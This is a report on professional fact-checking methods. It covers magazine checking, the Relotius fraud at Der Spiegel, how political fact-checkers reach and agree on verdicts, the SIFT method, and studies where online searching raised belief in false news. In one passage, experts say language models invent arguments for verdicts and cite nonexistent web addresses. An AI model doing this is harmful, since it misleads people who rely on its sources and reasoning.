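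To check a quotation, the checker listens to the recording or reads the transcript. Removing an "um" is acceptable, and lightly correcting grammar usually is, but rearranging the words or taking them out of context is not. Publications disagree about whether to read the quotation back to the speaker. Borel advises against it because people almost always try to change what they said. Of the editors she and her colleagues interviewed, nineteen did not allow anyone to show sources unpublished material, while four let sources review it if they changed only facts. Heidi Schultz, a checker at *National Geographic*, would have preferred more openness. She said that hiding the wording made some people defensive and could lead them to miss the question she needed answered. At *The Atlantic*, a speaker's objection is not enough to remove a quotation. Rolzhausen asks whether the words are accurate,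 whether the article attributes them to the right person and whether the context is fair.

A recording is not enough to check a paraphrase, because the writer may have misunderstood what the person said. For technical material, Borel suggests turning the sentence into a question, such as "Is it correct that your research suggests…?" For a sensitive event, she prefers an open request, such as asking the person to describe the night of the accident, and then asking further questions if the story has changed. The open request is probably the better test, since people can agree to a sentence out of politeness or haste.

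General statements are harder to check because a single document rarely settles them. Katie Palmer, then an editor at *Wired*, told Borel and colleagues that anyone can find something to support any conclusion. She wanted checkers to search the scientific literature to find out whether a study was an anomaly or agreed with decades of other research. Rolzhausen's calls to Choudary and Bunzel served a similar purpose. The solution is often a more cautious sentence. Borel reports that another checker calls words like "sometimes" and "may" "the error bars of fact-checking".

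Borel wants checkers to use primary sources where possible, such as the person involved, an official transcript or the research paper itself. She does not count Wikipedia or a page of Google results as a primary source, though either can lead to one. The Stanford checkers relied more on Wikipedia, but they were finding out who ran a website, and a quick outside description is often enough for that. Even primary sources can leave some doubt, and Borel accepts that a checker must at some point trust a source or go on checking forever. She therefore asks early on whether the person is an expert, whether their peers respect them and what they stand to gain.

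### When every fact is right and the text is wrong

Borel also tells checkers to consider whether the facts add up to a reasonable truth. A case in *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) illustrates that they may not. This is the final report of an inquiry that the German news magazine Der Spiegel set up after its reporter Claas Relotius turned out to have invented much of his work. The inquiry also examined other people's articles.

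One of them described an adventurous search for a German who called himself Tatunca and was said to live in the jungle as the chief of a tribe. At the end of the journey, the reporter met him by chance in a shopping centre. That meeting did happen, but the article left out that the reporter had already run into Tatunca on the first day, when the photographer lost his suitcase and went to buy clothes. Mentioning the earlier meeting would have undermined the story of a search.

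A 2004 profile of the novelist Martin Walser contained a subtler error, one that a checker could have missed even after verifying every sentence in the passage. The profile opens with Walser's face turning to marble as he hears a rumour that he has not won the Nobel Prize, and the next paragraph names the winner, Elfriede Jelinek. Walser complained that he had learned of her prize only well after the interview. The reporter replied that he had never written otherwise, since the rumour and the name were in separate paragraphs, and that the passage was perhaps "a bit crooked" but not false.

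The fault in the Tatunca article was something the writer had left out, so a checker had nothing on the page to underline. The inquiry proposed a rule that an article's plot and sequence must reflect what happened and that writers may not omit anything essential. To apply such a rule, a checker has to ask the people involved what happened, as well as whether particular sentences are correct.

### Why the checker must not be the writer

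Writers and editors may spend months on a story, and Borel and colleagues argue that both can become too attached to the narrative or misjudge how trustworthy a source is. Wood had good reason to believe Cerantonio, who had spoken to him for hours. Rolzhausen, who did not have that history, asked whether the sentence was true of the group's supporters in general.

Some editors in the 2018 survey thought a separate checker was unnecessary because well-trained journalists and editors should get the facts right themselves. Supporters of the magazine model replied that checkers often catch mistakes by writers with years of experience. Neither side had counted the errors, but the supporters' case seems stronger because training does little to help people notice assumptions they don't know they are making.

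However, a separate checker can make writers lazy. One checker told the *Spiegel* inquiry that some journalists used the checking department to make badly researched stories printable. The inquiry suggested publishing one randomly chosen article each week without the department's check, so that every writer would have to work as if nobody else would check the article.

### What the newspaper model gives up

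Many editors who follow the newspaper model told Borel and colleagues that they used a "sniff test" or "gut check", checking a statement only if it sounded wrong to them. Copy editors may then compare some details with written sources, but they don't usually call the people in the story.

This saves a lot of time and works reasonably well for short reports whose facts are easy to confirm, but it doesn't protect against errors that sound right. Wood's sentence about leaders removing themselves from Islam might well have passed a sniff test, since it fitted the rest of the article and came from a well-placed source.

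The newspaper model used to compensate with several layers of editing. The science journalist George Johnson compared these layers to a series of nets and said that only one or two were left. Some online editors also rely on being able to correct a story after it appears, but this is weak protection if nobody notices the error or acts on it. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97 percent of errors went uncorrected. Outlets check stories taken from other publications even less. About half of the outlets that published such stories did not check them at all, and another 19 percent checked only basic facts such as names and dates.

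For checkers without much money, Borel suggests starting with passages that could lead to a lawsuit, difficult technical explanations, and facts that are easy to look up but also easy to get wrong. They can use official websites instead of interviews, and several reliable secondary sources when they can't reach a primary one in time. She also suggests making the writer responsible for quotations and other information from sources, which is risky because the writer may be the only one who knows what a source said.

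### Who checks, and with what training, time and pay

The 2018 survey had 301 responses, from 79 outlets that cover science, 165 journalists, 35 fact-checkers and 22 journalism programmes. The researchers also conducted 91 interviews. Only about a third of the 247 outlets on their list took part, and outlets that care about checking may have been more willing to answer.

About two-thirds of the outlets said they had formal fact-checking, but designated fact-checkers did the work at only about a third. Copy editors did it at 15 percent, editors at 18 percent and the writers themselves at 20 percent, while most of the others used a combination of these. Evidently "formal fact-checking" often means something less than a separate person going through every line.

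Of the outlets that used fact-checkers, 61 percent gave them no written guidelines and 57 percent did not train them. (A later passage in the survey report gives 57 percent as the share that did provide training, but this contradicts both the chart and the summary.) However, 60 percent of the checkers said a publication had trained them, and 30 percent said they had taught themselves. Although they checked science stories, 87 percent had no science degree. They relied on finding and questioning people who knew the subject.

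Two outlets gave time targets. The nature magazine *bioGraphic* suggested eight to twelve hours for a story. *Discover* allowed three to four hours for an item of 235 words and up to 25 hours for a feature of 3,100, or about 124 words an hour. At that speed, a 500-word text would take four hours, while the rater of Gemini's answers who spoke to the *Guardian* had 15 minutes for about as many words. Professional checkers do not always get the time they need either. One told the researchers that at least two outlets capped her hours on a story, and at *Der Spiegel* checkers sometimes had four hours for a long article that had taken a reporter weeks.

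Pay varied widely, and the checkers in the survey reported higher rates than the editors did, perhaps because the researchers happened to interview more experienced checkers. More recent figures are higher but come from weaker evidence. Cross (2025) put the usual starting rate at $50 an hour, and paid for a checker herself after learning that book publishers do not employ them. The job site ZipRecruiter (2026) gives an average of just under $48 an hour for freelance checking in the United States.

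| Source of the figure | Hourly pay | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 editors, 2018 | $15 to $50 | $27.76 | $27.20 |
| Fact-checkers interviewed, 2018 | $19.28 to $75 | $34.27 | $30 |
| Cross, 2025 | Often starts at $50 | – | – |
| ZipRecruiter, June 2026 | Mostly $24.28 to $61.78 | $47.71 | – |

The survey's figures on staffing and training are harder to update. Poynter's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) is recent, but it covers political fact-checking organisations.

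### How Relotius deceived his checkers

*Der Spiegel* had far more checkers than most publications. Its checking and research department employed about 80 people, around 50 of whom verified articles. Relotius still published about 60 articles in the magazine and on its website and won about 40 prizes before *Der Spiegel* announced in December 2018 that he had been falsifying his work.

Relotius misled the checkers partly by telling them where to look. According to the inquiry, he would ask them to recheck a minor detail because he was unsure of it, and tell them not to bother with another because he had got it from the local police. Rolzhausen's question about the author's worries works only if the author answers honestly, and Relotius used the same kind of conversation to draw attention away from his inventions. When something was impossible to verify, he said that he had seen it himself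 or read it in files on site.

The article that led to Relotius's exposure was "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border"), published in November 2018. Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, wrote about migrants travelling through Mexico, and Relotius wrote about an armed militia waiting for them on the American side. Moreno noticed that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof. Before the article came out, Moreno sent his evidence to the checker in confidence. The checker replied that he was responsible only for the normal verification of the text and otherwise had to believe the author.

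So Moreno drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to find Tim Foley, another militia member in the story, and showed him a photograph of Relotius. Foley said he did not know him. Maloof said the same and showed the camera his hands, which had none of the tattoos Relotius had described.

Relotius answered with an email from Foley's wife, which he had altered to suggest he had met her husband. Ullrich Fichtner, one of the editors handling the case, thought the email undermined Moreno's videos. Relotius also had an email from another supposed militia member. To show how easily anyone could fake such a message, Moreno had a friend set up an address that differed from the sender's by one digit, and used it to send the newsroom an absurd confirmation of the whole story. Relotius confessed a few days later, the same day his colleagues opened his work mailbox and found the forgery.

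It is unclear how much of this a better check would have prevented. Lucas Graves, who studied American fact-checking organisations, said in Bangor Daily News (2018) that this kind of checking may catch slips but does not aim to catch deliberate fabrication. *Der Spiegel*'s first account, quoted by the blogger ayjay in *advice for der spiegel*, contradicted itself. It said that the magazine reviewed the accuracy of every fact, but also that reporting from the scene rested on trust in the reporter. The checking department's managers were more critical of themselves, concluding that very careful work could have put them on Relotius's trail if they had been sceptical of him to begin with.

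Good evidence supports the managers' view. In 2015, a reader used a simple Google search to find errors in a story by Relotius about a woman who kept a First World War shell as a vase. He wrote to the magazine, but nobody replied. When the department re-examined all of Relotius's articles, it found glaring mistakes that the responsible checker had missed. Catching enough small errors would have given someone a reason to telephone the people in the stories, though it would not have proved fraud, since an invented conversation in a distant place may contradict no document.

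The checker was formally separate from the writer, but less so in practice. He had been attached to Relotius's department since 2001 and checked its stories on every country and subject, seldom consulting specialist colleagues. Those colleagues noticed that the manuscripts he checked had almost no corrections. The magazine's rules also required less verification for descriptions of places and social settings, which made up much of Relotius's writing.

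Other people relied on a failed check. In 2017, colleagues from *Der Spiegel*'s television company went to Iraq to film a boy from one of Relotius's articles. They found that he had a different name, was in a different prison and probably was not the brother of the other boy in the story. They accepted Relotius's explanations and did not investigate further, partly because they assumed that the fact-checking department had verified the article.

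The inquiry proposed choosing one article at random each week for a deeper check. The checker would ask for notes, photographs and recordings, and for the contact details of the people in the story and of any interpreter or driver. A reporter who invented material would then know that they would eventually be caught. The inquiry was limited because Relotius declined to speak to it and two of its three members worked for *Der Spiegel*, but this proposal is sensible and fairly cheap.

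Its weak point is that the writer would still supply the evidence, and Relotius had shown that he was willing to forge it. Moreno succeeded because he used evidence that Relotius had not given him: a newspaper photograph, an Instagram profile and two men he tracked down himself. A checker can do the same on a smaller scale by looking up some of the contacts instead of using the writer's list. The same precaution applies when an AI model supplies both a claim and its reference.

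## Checking one public claim and reaching a verdict

Political fact-checkers start with a public statement instead of an annotated draft. The speaker often gives no source and may not want to help them check the claim. Fact-checkers also have to publish their reasons, because some readers will want the speaker to be right.

PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, which mostly check American politicians, describe their methods online, as does Full Fact. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, has a common code for such organisations, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Signatories promise to treat all sides alike, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes openly. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria.

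Some of the criteria would work almost unchanged as instructions to a checker. Signatories must identify the source of all significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. They must use the best primary source available, and explain why if they rely on a secondary one. They must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one exists. They must set out the evidence on both sides and mention any interests that might have influenced a source.

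### From a statement to a verdict

Choosing what to check takes judgment. Full Fact (2025) favours claims by prominent people, claims that keep coming back and claims that could do harm. Its staff have found well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. According to *Our Process*, FactCheck.org tries to spend equal time on Republicans and Democrats by reviewing what they say in the same settings, such as Sunday talk shows. FactCheck.org drops a statement if the speaker's evidence shows that it is accurate, so its articles can't show how often politicians are wrong.

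The checker then works out what the speaker said and meant. Full Fact explains in *How we fact check* that it examines the assumption behind a claim as well as the evidence for it, because people can use correct facts to make a misleading point. Some statements turn out to be opinions rather than checkable claims.

Next, the checker asks the speaker for evidence. FactCheck.org puts the burden of proof on the speaker, but it does its own research if the speaker sends nothing useful, so silence alone does not make a claim false. Under the IFCN code, the checker need not delay the fact-check if the speaker fails to reply in time, and can still judge the original statement if the speaker replies by adding caveats. Online posts often have no identifiable author, so Holan (2022) suggests in *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* that reporters look for a citation or small print in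 the image itself.

PolitiFact reporters following Holan's checklist then look for earlier fact-checks, confirm their sources independently, and use search engines. One or two queries are not enough, so for a claim about climate change they also search for terms such as "carbon emissions" and "extreme weather". They also use newspaper archives, records of political donations and the Internet Archive's copies of pages that have disappeared, because ordinary searches miss some evidence.

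The search should end at the original source. Katie Sanders, PolitiFact's managing editor, told Poynter that journalists should read the study, not only an article about it. She often sees people learn one fact and then exaggerate it. FactCheck.org takes congressional votes from official records and employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Full Fact prefers data tables to press releases and aims for at least two sources for the central claim.

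Experts help with evidence that a reporter could misread. PolitiFact's reporters ask them whether anyone they respect might disagree, which is an easy way to find out whether an opinion is widely shared. The reporters also send them the fact-check, and the experts can then point out mistakes.

All three organisations involve people other than the reporter in reaching a verdict. At Full Fact, another researcher reviews every article. At FactCheck.org, four people who did not work on the story usually read it, and one of them checks it word by word. At PolitiFact, the reporter suggests a rating and three editors decide.

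### How PolitiFact rated a claim about Boeing

In August 2012 Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, told the Republican National Convention that President Obama and his National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had sued Boeing over its decision to open a plant in her state. The next afternoon a journalist from the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) watched PolitiFact's editors rate the claim, and described the meeting in *How 'half true' happens* (2012).

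The claim was an obvious choice because Governor Haley had made it to a national audience. When PolitiFact asked her office about it, her spokesman argued that Obama was accountable for the board's actions because he had appointed its members. The board had filed a complaint that called Boeing to a hearing, not to court. The reporter, Jon Greenberg, suggested "Half True", the third of PolitiFact's six ratings.

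The editors, led by Bill Adair, had a checklist of four questions. They first asked whether the statement was literally true, and agreed that it was not. They then asked whether there was another way to read it. "Sued" might be shorthand for a similar legal process, and holding a president responsible for the board was not unreasonable. Third, they asked whether anyone had contacted Haley. Finally, they asked how PolitiFact had ruled on similar statements, which it had apparently rated "Half True". One editor thought the rating was right because Obama "doesn't have his fingerprints on this at all", and the others agreed.

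The procedure was careful, but it did not determine the grade. Haley's sentence makes at least three claims: that the board took legal action against Boeing, that the action was a lawsuit, and that Obama was responsible for it. The first is true, the second is false, and the third depends on what "responsible" means. The four questions don't establish how much each claim counts, so another panel could have followed them and chosen "Mostly False". Looking at precedents makes ratings more consistent, but it can also repeat an old misjudgment in new cases. Readers would have learned more from a sentence explaining that the board, whose members the president appoints, filed a complaint against Boeing but did not sue it.

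Accounts differ on how many editors must agree. CJR reports that all three had to, while a PolitiFact article about a public event in Florida says a majority is enough. The difference matters because, under majority rule, two editors can reach a verdict without resolving the third's doubts.

### A trail that another person can retrace

Editors and readers can question a verdict only if they can see how the checker reached it. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each, and asked them to talk through a claim they had recently checked. All ten thought it was important to link to the sources, data and tools they had used, so that readers could repeat the check. One Polish checker wanted readers to be able to follow every step, including which database to open and which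 page to find. Another avoided paid software because her readers could not use it.

The trail must show more than links to the evidence. It must also show which terms the checker searched for, why they chose one source over another and how the evidence leads to the verdict. The interviewees judged evidence in much the same way. The director of a Polish organisation asked whether a report was relevant to the question, whether it covered the right period, whether anyone had criticised its methods and how much the data had already been processed.

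Interviewees acknowledged that research can be chaotic and that the published article leaves out many of the steps. Readers can check the evidence the checker used, but they will seldom learn about searches that found nothing. An editor also needs to know about those searches to judge whether the checker looked hard enough.

Because they wanted a trail, the interviewees were also wary of software that delivers verdicts. Several did not understand the confidence scores such tools give, and one asked how 65 percent differed from 74. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would have welcomed a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. An Indian checker disagreed, saying that a score reassured him when he was only half sure that something was AI-generated. That seems risky unless he knows how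 the tool arrives at its scores. An American journalist said that when an AI tool cites sources, she would still open every one to make sure it supported the tool's claim.

Four experts from leading fact-checking organisations were similarly doubtful about letting AI write a complete fact-check, according to *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025). Most knew of no suitable tool, so their answers were partly predictions. All four said that language models invent material. One had seen models make up arguments for a verdict when the evidence clearly contradicted it, and another had seen them cite web addresses that did not exist. The second expert also complained that the models summarised the evidence without using it to argue for the verdict.

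The research team, which included people from Full Fact and two other fact-checking organisations, then built a system called QRAFT to attempt the task. QRAFT received the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so it only had to write the article. One AI agent planned it, a second wrote it and a third questioned the writer as an editor would. The articles scored better than those of other systems on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers found them considerably worse than articles by experts. QRAFT used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and current models would probably write much better drafts. But a person would still have to retrace the evidence before publishing a draft under their name, and fluent writing can make a missing step harder to notice.

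### How often professional checkers agree

If these methods work, separate organisations should usually reach the same verdict on the same claim. Studies of this agreement appear to contradict each other. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) summarises the earlier ones. Michelle Amazeen (2015, 2016) found that checkers gave consistent verdicts on advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. Marietta and colleagues (2015) found substantial differences between PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism.

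Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared how PolitiFact and the Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces the abstract of her draft. Only about one statement in ten was checked by both organisations, and their ratings of those statements had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.52. Lim considered this much too low by the standards of social science. The archived article *Fact checking* gives counts that apparently come from the same draft. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the Fact Checker 325, with 77 statements in common. They gave the same rating to 49 of these and close ratings to another 22.

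The same results can look like poor agreement or like 92 percent agreement, depending on the measure. The ratings matched exactly for 64 percent of the 77 statements. If chance alone would have produced a match for about 25 percent, kappa is (0.64 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.52. The 92 percent figure also includes close ratings. Simple kappa counts any mismatch as a full disagreement, whether it is "Half True" against "Mostly False" or "True" against "False". The size of the overlap also depends on whose checks it is measured against, since the 77 statements are 7 percent of PolitiFact's checks but 24 percent of the Fact Checker's.

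In the published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Lim was more positive. The two organisations did fairly well on obvious truths and falsehoods but agreed less often on claims in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

For the much larger 2023 study, researchers collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact and used software to find matching claims. PolitiFact had checked 749 of Snopes's claims, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

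| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating systems | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam", which PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that Congress had not raised its own pay by 21 percent. Snopes chose "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| Similar but not identical claims | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, PolitiFact whether only one died that day |
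| Snopes could not settle the claim | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine "Unproven". Three days later PolitiFact called it "False" |
| Contradictory verdicts | 1 | Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should face deportation. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, PolitiFact any American |

The researchers concluded that only one of the 749 pairs truly conflicted, which overstates how well Snopes and PolitiFact agree. Without the 57 pairs about different claims, which are not evidence either way, the sites gave identical ratings to 521 of 692 claims, or about 75 percent. The researchers also explained the differences after seeing them, and they do not report examining the matching pairs as closely. Most claims on both sites were false, which makes it easier for two checkers to agree by chance. Still, the study is good evidence that the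 two sites rarely contradict each other outright.

However, fact-checkers do not always work independently. PolitiFact cited Snopes's article when it rated the DMX rumour, and Holan's checklist tells reporters to look for earlier fact-checks. This is a sensible way to reach the right answer, but it means the second verdict counts for less as separate evidence.

The studies differ partly because they used different claims. Lim's came from election candidates, who often speak ambiguously, while Snopes and PolitiFact also checked rumours like the one about DMX. How researchers treat neighbouring grades accounts for more of the gap. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) examined these two problems separately in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, which compared the *Washington Post*'s and PolitiFact's checks of Donald Trump.

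### Whether every checked statement is a plain fact

Fact-checkers could agree with each other and still be rating things that are not facts. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events happen. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate.

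PolitiFact's rating of Haley's statement is an example of the first habit, because one grade covered three claims. An invented example of the second is a prediction that a tax cut will create a million jobs. A checker can find out whether any economist has forecast this, but not yet whether it is true.

Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples from several outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selective sampling they criticised. This is a good answer to a condemnation of fact-checking as a whole, because occasional efforts elsewhere are weak evidence about organisations with an established method. It is a weaker answer to the point about statements with several parts, because PolitiFact has an established method and still graded Haley's sentence as a unit.

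Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, responded that Amazeen had inferred accuracy from agreement among fact-checkers. He argued that checkers might agree because they share political biases as easily as because they have access to the truth. He also accused her of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

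Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy, but "as easily" goes too far for simple claims. Congressional salaries have not changed since 2009, and anyone can look this up, whatever their politics. But no single record settles disputes about the causes of economic or social problems. His objection is a good reason for checkers to limit what they rate, but not to stop checking claims altogether.

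### Designing a verdict scale

Fact-checkers use many verdict labels. The 1,227 fact-checks that the QRAFT team used for testing have 22, including "Faux" and "Pants on Fire". Checkers disagree most about the middle grades, so a scale with fewer middle grades should be more consistent, but the improvement may be modest. When the 2023 study merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact rose only from 69.6 to 74.2 percent.

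Slightly more than half of the 228 differences arose because the two organisations focused on different things or checked different claims. Splitting a statement into single claims and recording the exact wording of each would probably help more than removing grades. It would also reduce the need for "Half True", which often describes a statement with both true and false parts.

Even a short scale needs a "could not determine" option. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist cited in CJR, criticised PolitiFact's scale for working badly with unsubstantiated claims that nobody can disprove. His example was Senator Harry Reid's unfounded suggestion that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for a decade. Some of the checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed had abandoned claims for lack of information. Others published an "unverifiable" verdict because, as one put it, "the lack of information is also information".

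Publishing an "Unproven" verdict is the better practice for anyone who collects ratings, because forcing checkers to choose between true and false would record guesses as findings. But checkers should have to note where they looked, or "Unproven" will become an easy way to skip difficult claims. They should also date the verdict, since the DMX rumour's rating changed from "Unproven" to "False" in three days. Opinions and predictions need a separate label, because more searching will not settle them.

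Full Fact gives no ratings. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that ratings can be reductive, and that many claims are neither true nor false but lack vital context. Poynter (2017) warns that readers may notice only the rating and that editors' standards may shift over time. Omitting ratings suits readers, but a company that wants to count errors in AI answers needs categories. It can use a few and require a written reason for each verdict. If one checker marks Haley's claim false and another marks it true, a note reading "complaint, not lawsuit" shows that they disagree about the meaning of "sued", not about what the board did.

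## Investigating an unfamiliar source by searching

A political fact-checker can look up a congressional vote in an official record, but a search often leads to an unfamiliar website, and she has a minute or two to decide whether to rely on it. The Stanford fact-checkers evaluated such sites out of habit. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist now at the University of Washington, Bothell, has turned similar habits into a procedure called SIFT. People who search without such guidance can end up more mistaken than when they started.

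### The four moves of SIFT

SIFT stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) gives "stop" two meanings. Readers who land on a page should first ask whether they know the site and its reputation, and should not read on until they do. They should stop again later if their search has strayed from its purpose.

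Investigating the source means spending about sixty seconds finding out who produced the page. In Caulfield's example, someone watching a video about the benefits of milk should know if the dairy industry made it, although that would not prove the video wrong. Finding better coverage means leaving the page to look for a more trustworthy account of the same claim. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, someone who only wants to know about koalas doesn't need to research the foundation. Tracing means following a quotation, picture or research finding back to where it first appeared, to see what someone has cut or changed.

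A short project history called *SIFT* explains that Caulfield designed the moves to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, whose criteria he thought came from the way libraries select books. The history also shows why it matters to trace a citation to its source. Its list of criticisms credits a *Nature* study of searches that backfire to "Roozenbeek et al. (2024)", but the study that fits this description is *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, and Roozenbeek is not among them. Anyone who opened the article before copying the reference would have caught the mistake in seconds.

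### Carrying out the search

SIFT lists steps but doesn't specify most of the technique for carrying them out. The first decision is whether to search for the publisher or for the claim. Searching for the publisher is quick, and the result applies to everything on the site. A publisher search makes sense when the page is the only evidence for a claim. Searching for the claim is more direct when better-known sources have probably covered the same topic, as with the koalas.

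The wording of the query matters more than people tend to expect. The table again uses the invented Northfield Sleep Institute as its example. A maker of magnesium tablets secretly funds the institute, which coined the phrase "night magnesium debt".

| What the checker wants to know | What to type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the institute | "Northfield Sleep Institute" funding | Quotation marks keep the name together, and "funding" favours pages about the institute over pages by it |
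| What outsiders say about it | The same name, with a minus sign and "site:" before the institute's own web address | This removes the institute's pages from the results |
| Whether magnesium helps | magnesium insomnia trials review | A doctor who disagreed with the institute would use these words too |
| Where a figure came from | The figure, plus "magnesium" and "study" | The original research may not support the way the article uses it |

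None of these queries includes "night magnesium debt", because hardly anyone outside the institute would use the term. A checker should be equally wary of a query suggested by someone else, such as one in a post that tells readers exactly what to type.

The checker next practices click restraint, looking over the addresses and snippets to identify who produced each page before opening any. If she is investigating a publisher, the best page to open is usually an outside account that names its sources, because she can follow them. If she is checking a claim, she should look for whoever holds the original data or is responsible for the rule in question.

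A second page adds evidence only if its author could have found the information independently. Aslett and his co-authors note that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, so five pages may all repeat a single story. The checker therefore needs to check what each page cites.

Caulfield says that when to stop checking depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to repost an article may only need to know that the publication is reputable, while someone doing serious research may have to verify individual claims. SFU Library's *SIFT method*, a guide for university students, likewise advises that quick checks may be enough. A rater can reasonably stop when another page would be unlikely to change the verdict. Learning that a tablet maker funds the Northfield institute is enough reason to stop relying on its article, but not to mark the claim about magnesium false.

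The rater also needs a rule for giving up. If two or three differently worded searches find only sources with a stake in the matter, the verdict should be "could not determine". Participants in the *Nature* study received nearly the opposite advice.

### Five experiments in which searching backfired

Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching helps ordinary people recognise false news. For most of the experiments, they selected the most popular new article each day from each of five groups of American news sites. Two groups were mainstream, one liberal and one conservative, and the other three were low-quality sites. Professional fact-checkers rated every article, and the researchers classed it as "true" or "false or misleading" according to the most common rating. Participants judged the article's central claim as "true", "false or misleading", or impossible to determine.

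Participants in the search condition had to look for evidence from another source before answering and paste in a link to the best evidence they found. If they found nothing from a source they trusted, they were told to use the most relevant evidence "from any source, even one you don't trust".

| Study | Articles | People recruited | Comparison | Rise in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
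| 1 | Up to 48 hours old, 2019–20 | 3,006 | Searchers and non-searchers, assigned at random | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old, 2019–20 | 4,252, of whom 1,010 rated a false article | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Those from study 2, months later | 4,042, of whom 982 rated a false article | The same people before and after searching | 6.6 points |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old, 2020 | 1,130, of whom 386 rated a false article | The same people before and after searching | 6.7 points |
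| 5 | Up to 72 hours old, 2021 | 1,677 | Searchers and non-searchers, assigned at random | 10.7 points |

All five increases were statistically significant. In study 1, the share of "true" ratings for false articles rose by 19 percent in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 30 percent to about 36 percent.

In Study 2, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. Among those who had wrongly rated it true, only 5.8 percent switched to "false or misleading". The rate of switching from right to wrong was therefore about three times the rate of switching from wrong to right.

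Aslett and colleagues thought the problem might fade as fact-checks appeared, but in study 3 it was almost as large months later. In study 4, heavy news coverage of the pandemic did not remove it either.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. These increases were larger than those for false articles in the same studies, so searchers there became more likely to call any article true, but not clearly worse at telling true from false. The before-and-after studies are more worrying because belief rose by about 7 points for false articles and only 2 to 5 points for true ones. In every study, the gains for true articles were greatest when a low-quality site had published them, reaching 23 points in study 5. A rater who rejected everything from such sites would misjudge those true articles.

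Some of the articles rated false were also debatable. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42 on a version of kappa for several raters, and the effect was weaker for articles they agreed were false. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but on the true-or-false measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

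### Data voids and the "engineered famine"

This is probably because many searchers fell into data voids, where unreliable pages fill the results. In study 5, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results for each search. Aslett and colleagues checked the sites against reliability scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Of the people searching about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 percent of those searching about a true one.

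Queries that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other queries. Part of this gap arises because searching for a headline tends to return the article itself. When Aslett and colleagues removed the original article from the results, a gap remained, at 57 versus 18 percent.

One of the false articles had a headline beginning "U.S. faces engineered famine as COVID lockdowns and vax mandates". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Reliable outlets would have had little reason to use the phrase, because it implies that somebody caused the famine on purpose. Search engines look for pages that match the query, so someone who searched for the phrase to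 check the story mostly found pages by people who already believed it.

Copied headlines or addresses made up 9 percent of queries, so telling people not to paste in headlines would solve only a small part of the problem. Of every 100 queries, about 7 copied ones and about 19 others would have returned an unreliable site. Many people may have borrowed a striking phrase without copying the whole headline. The better instruction is to avoid wording that only the article's supporters would use. An earlier draft of the paper, *Do Your Own Research*, recommended teaching people to choose proper search terms. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed the data and concluded that how people searched mattered more to their trust in a false article than whether they searched at all.

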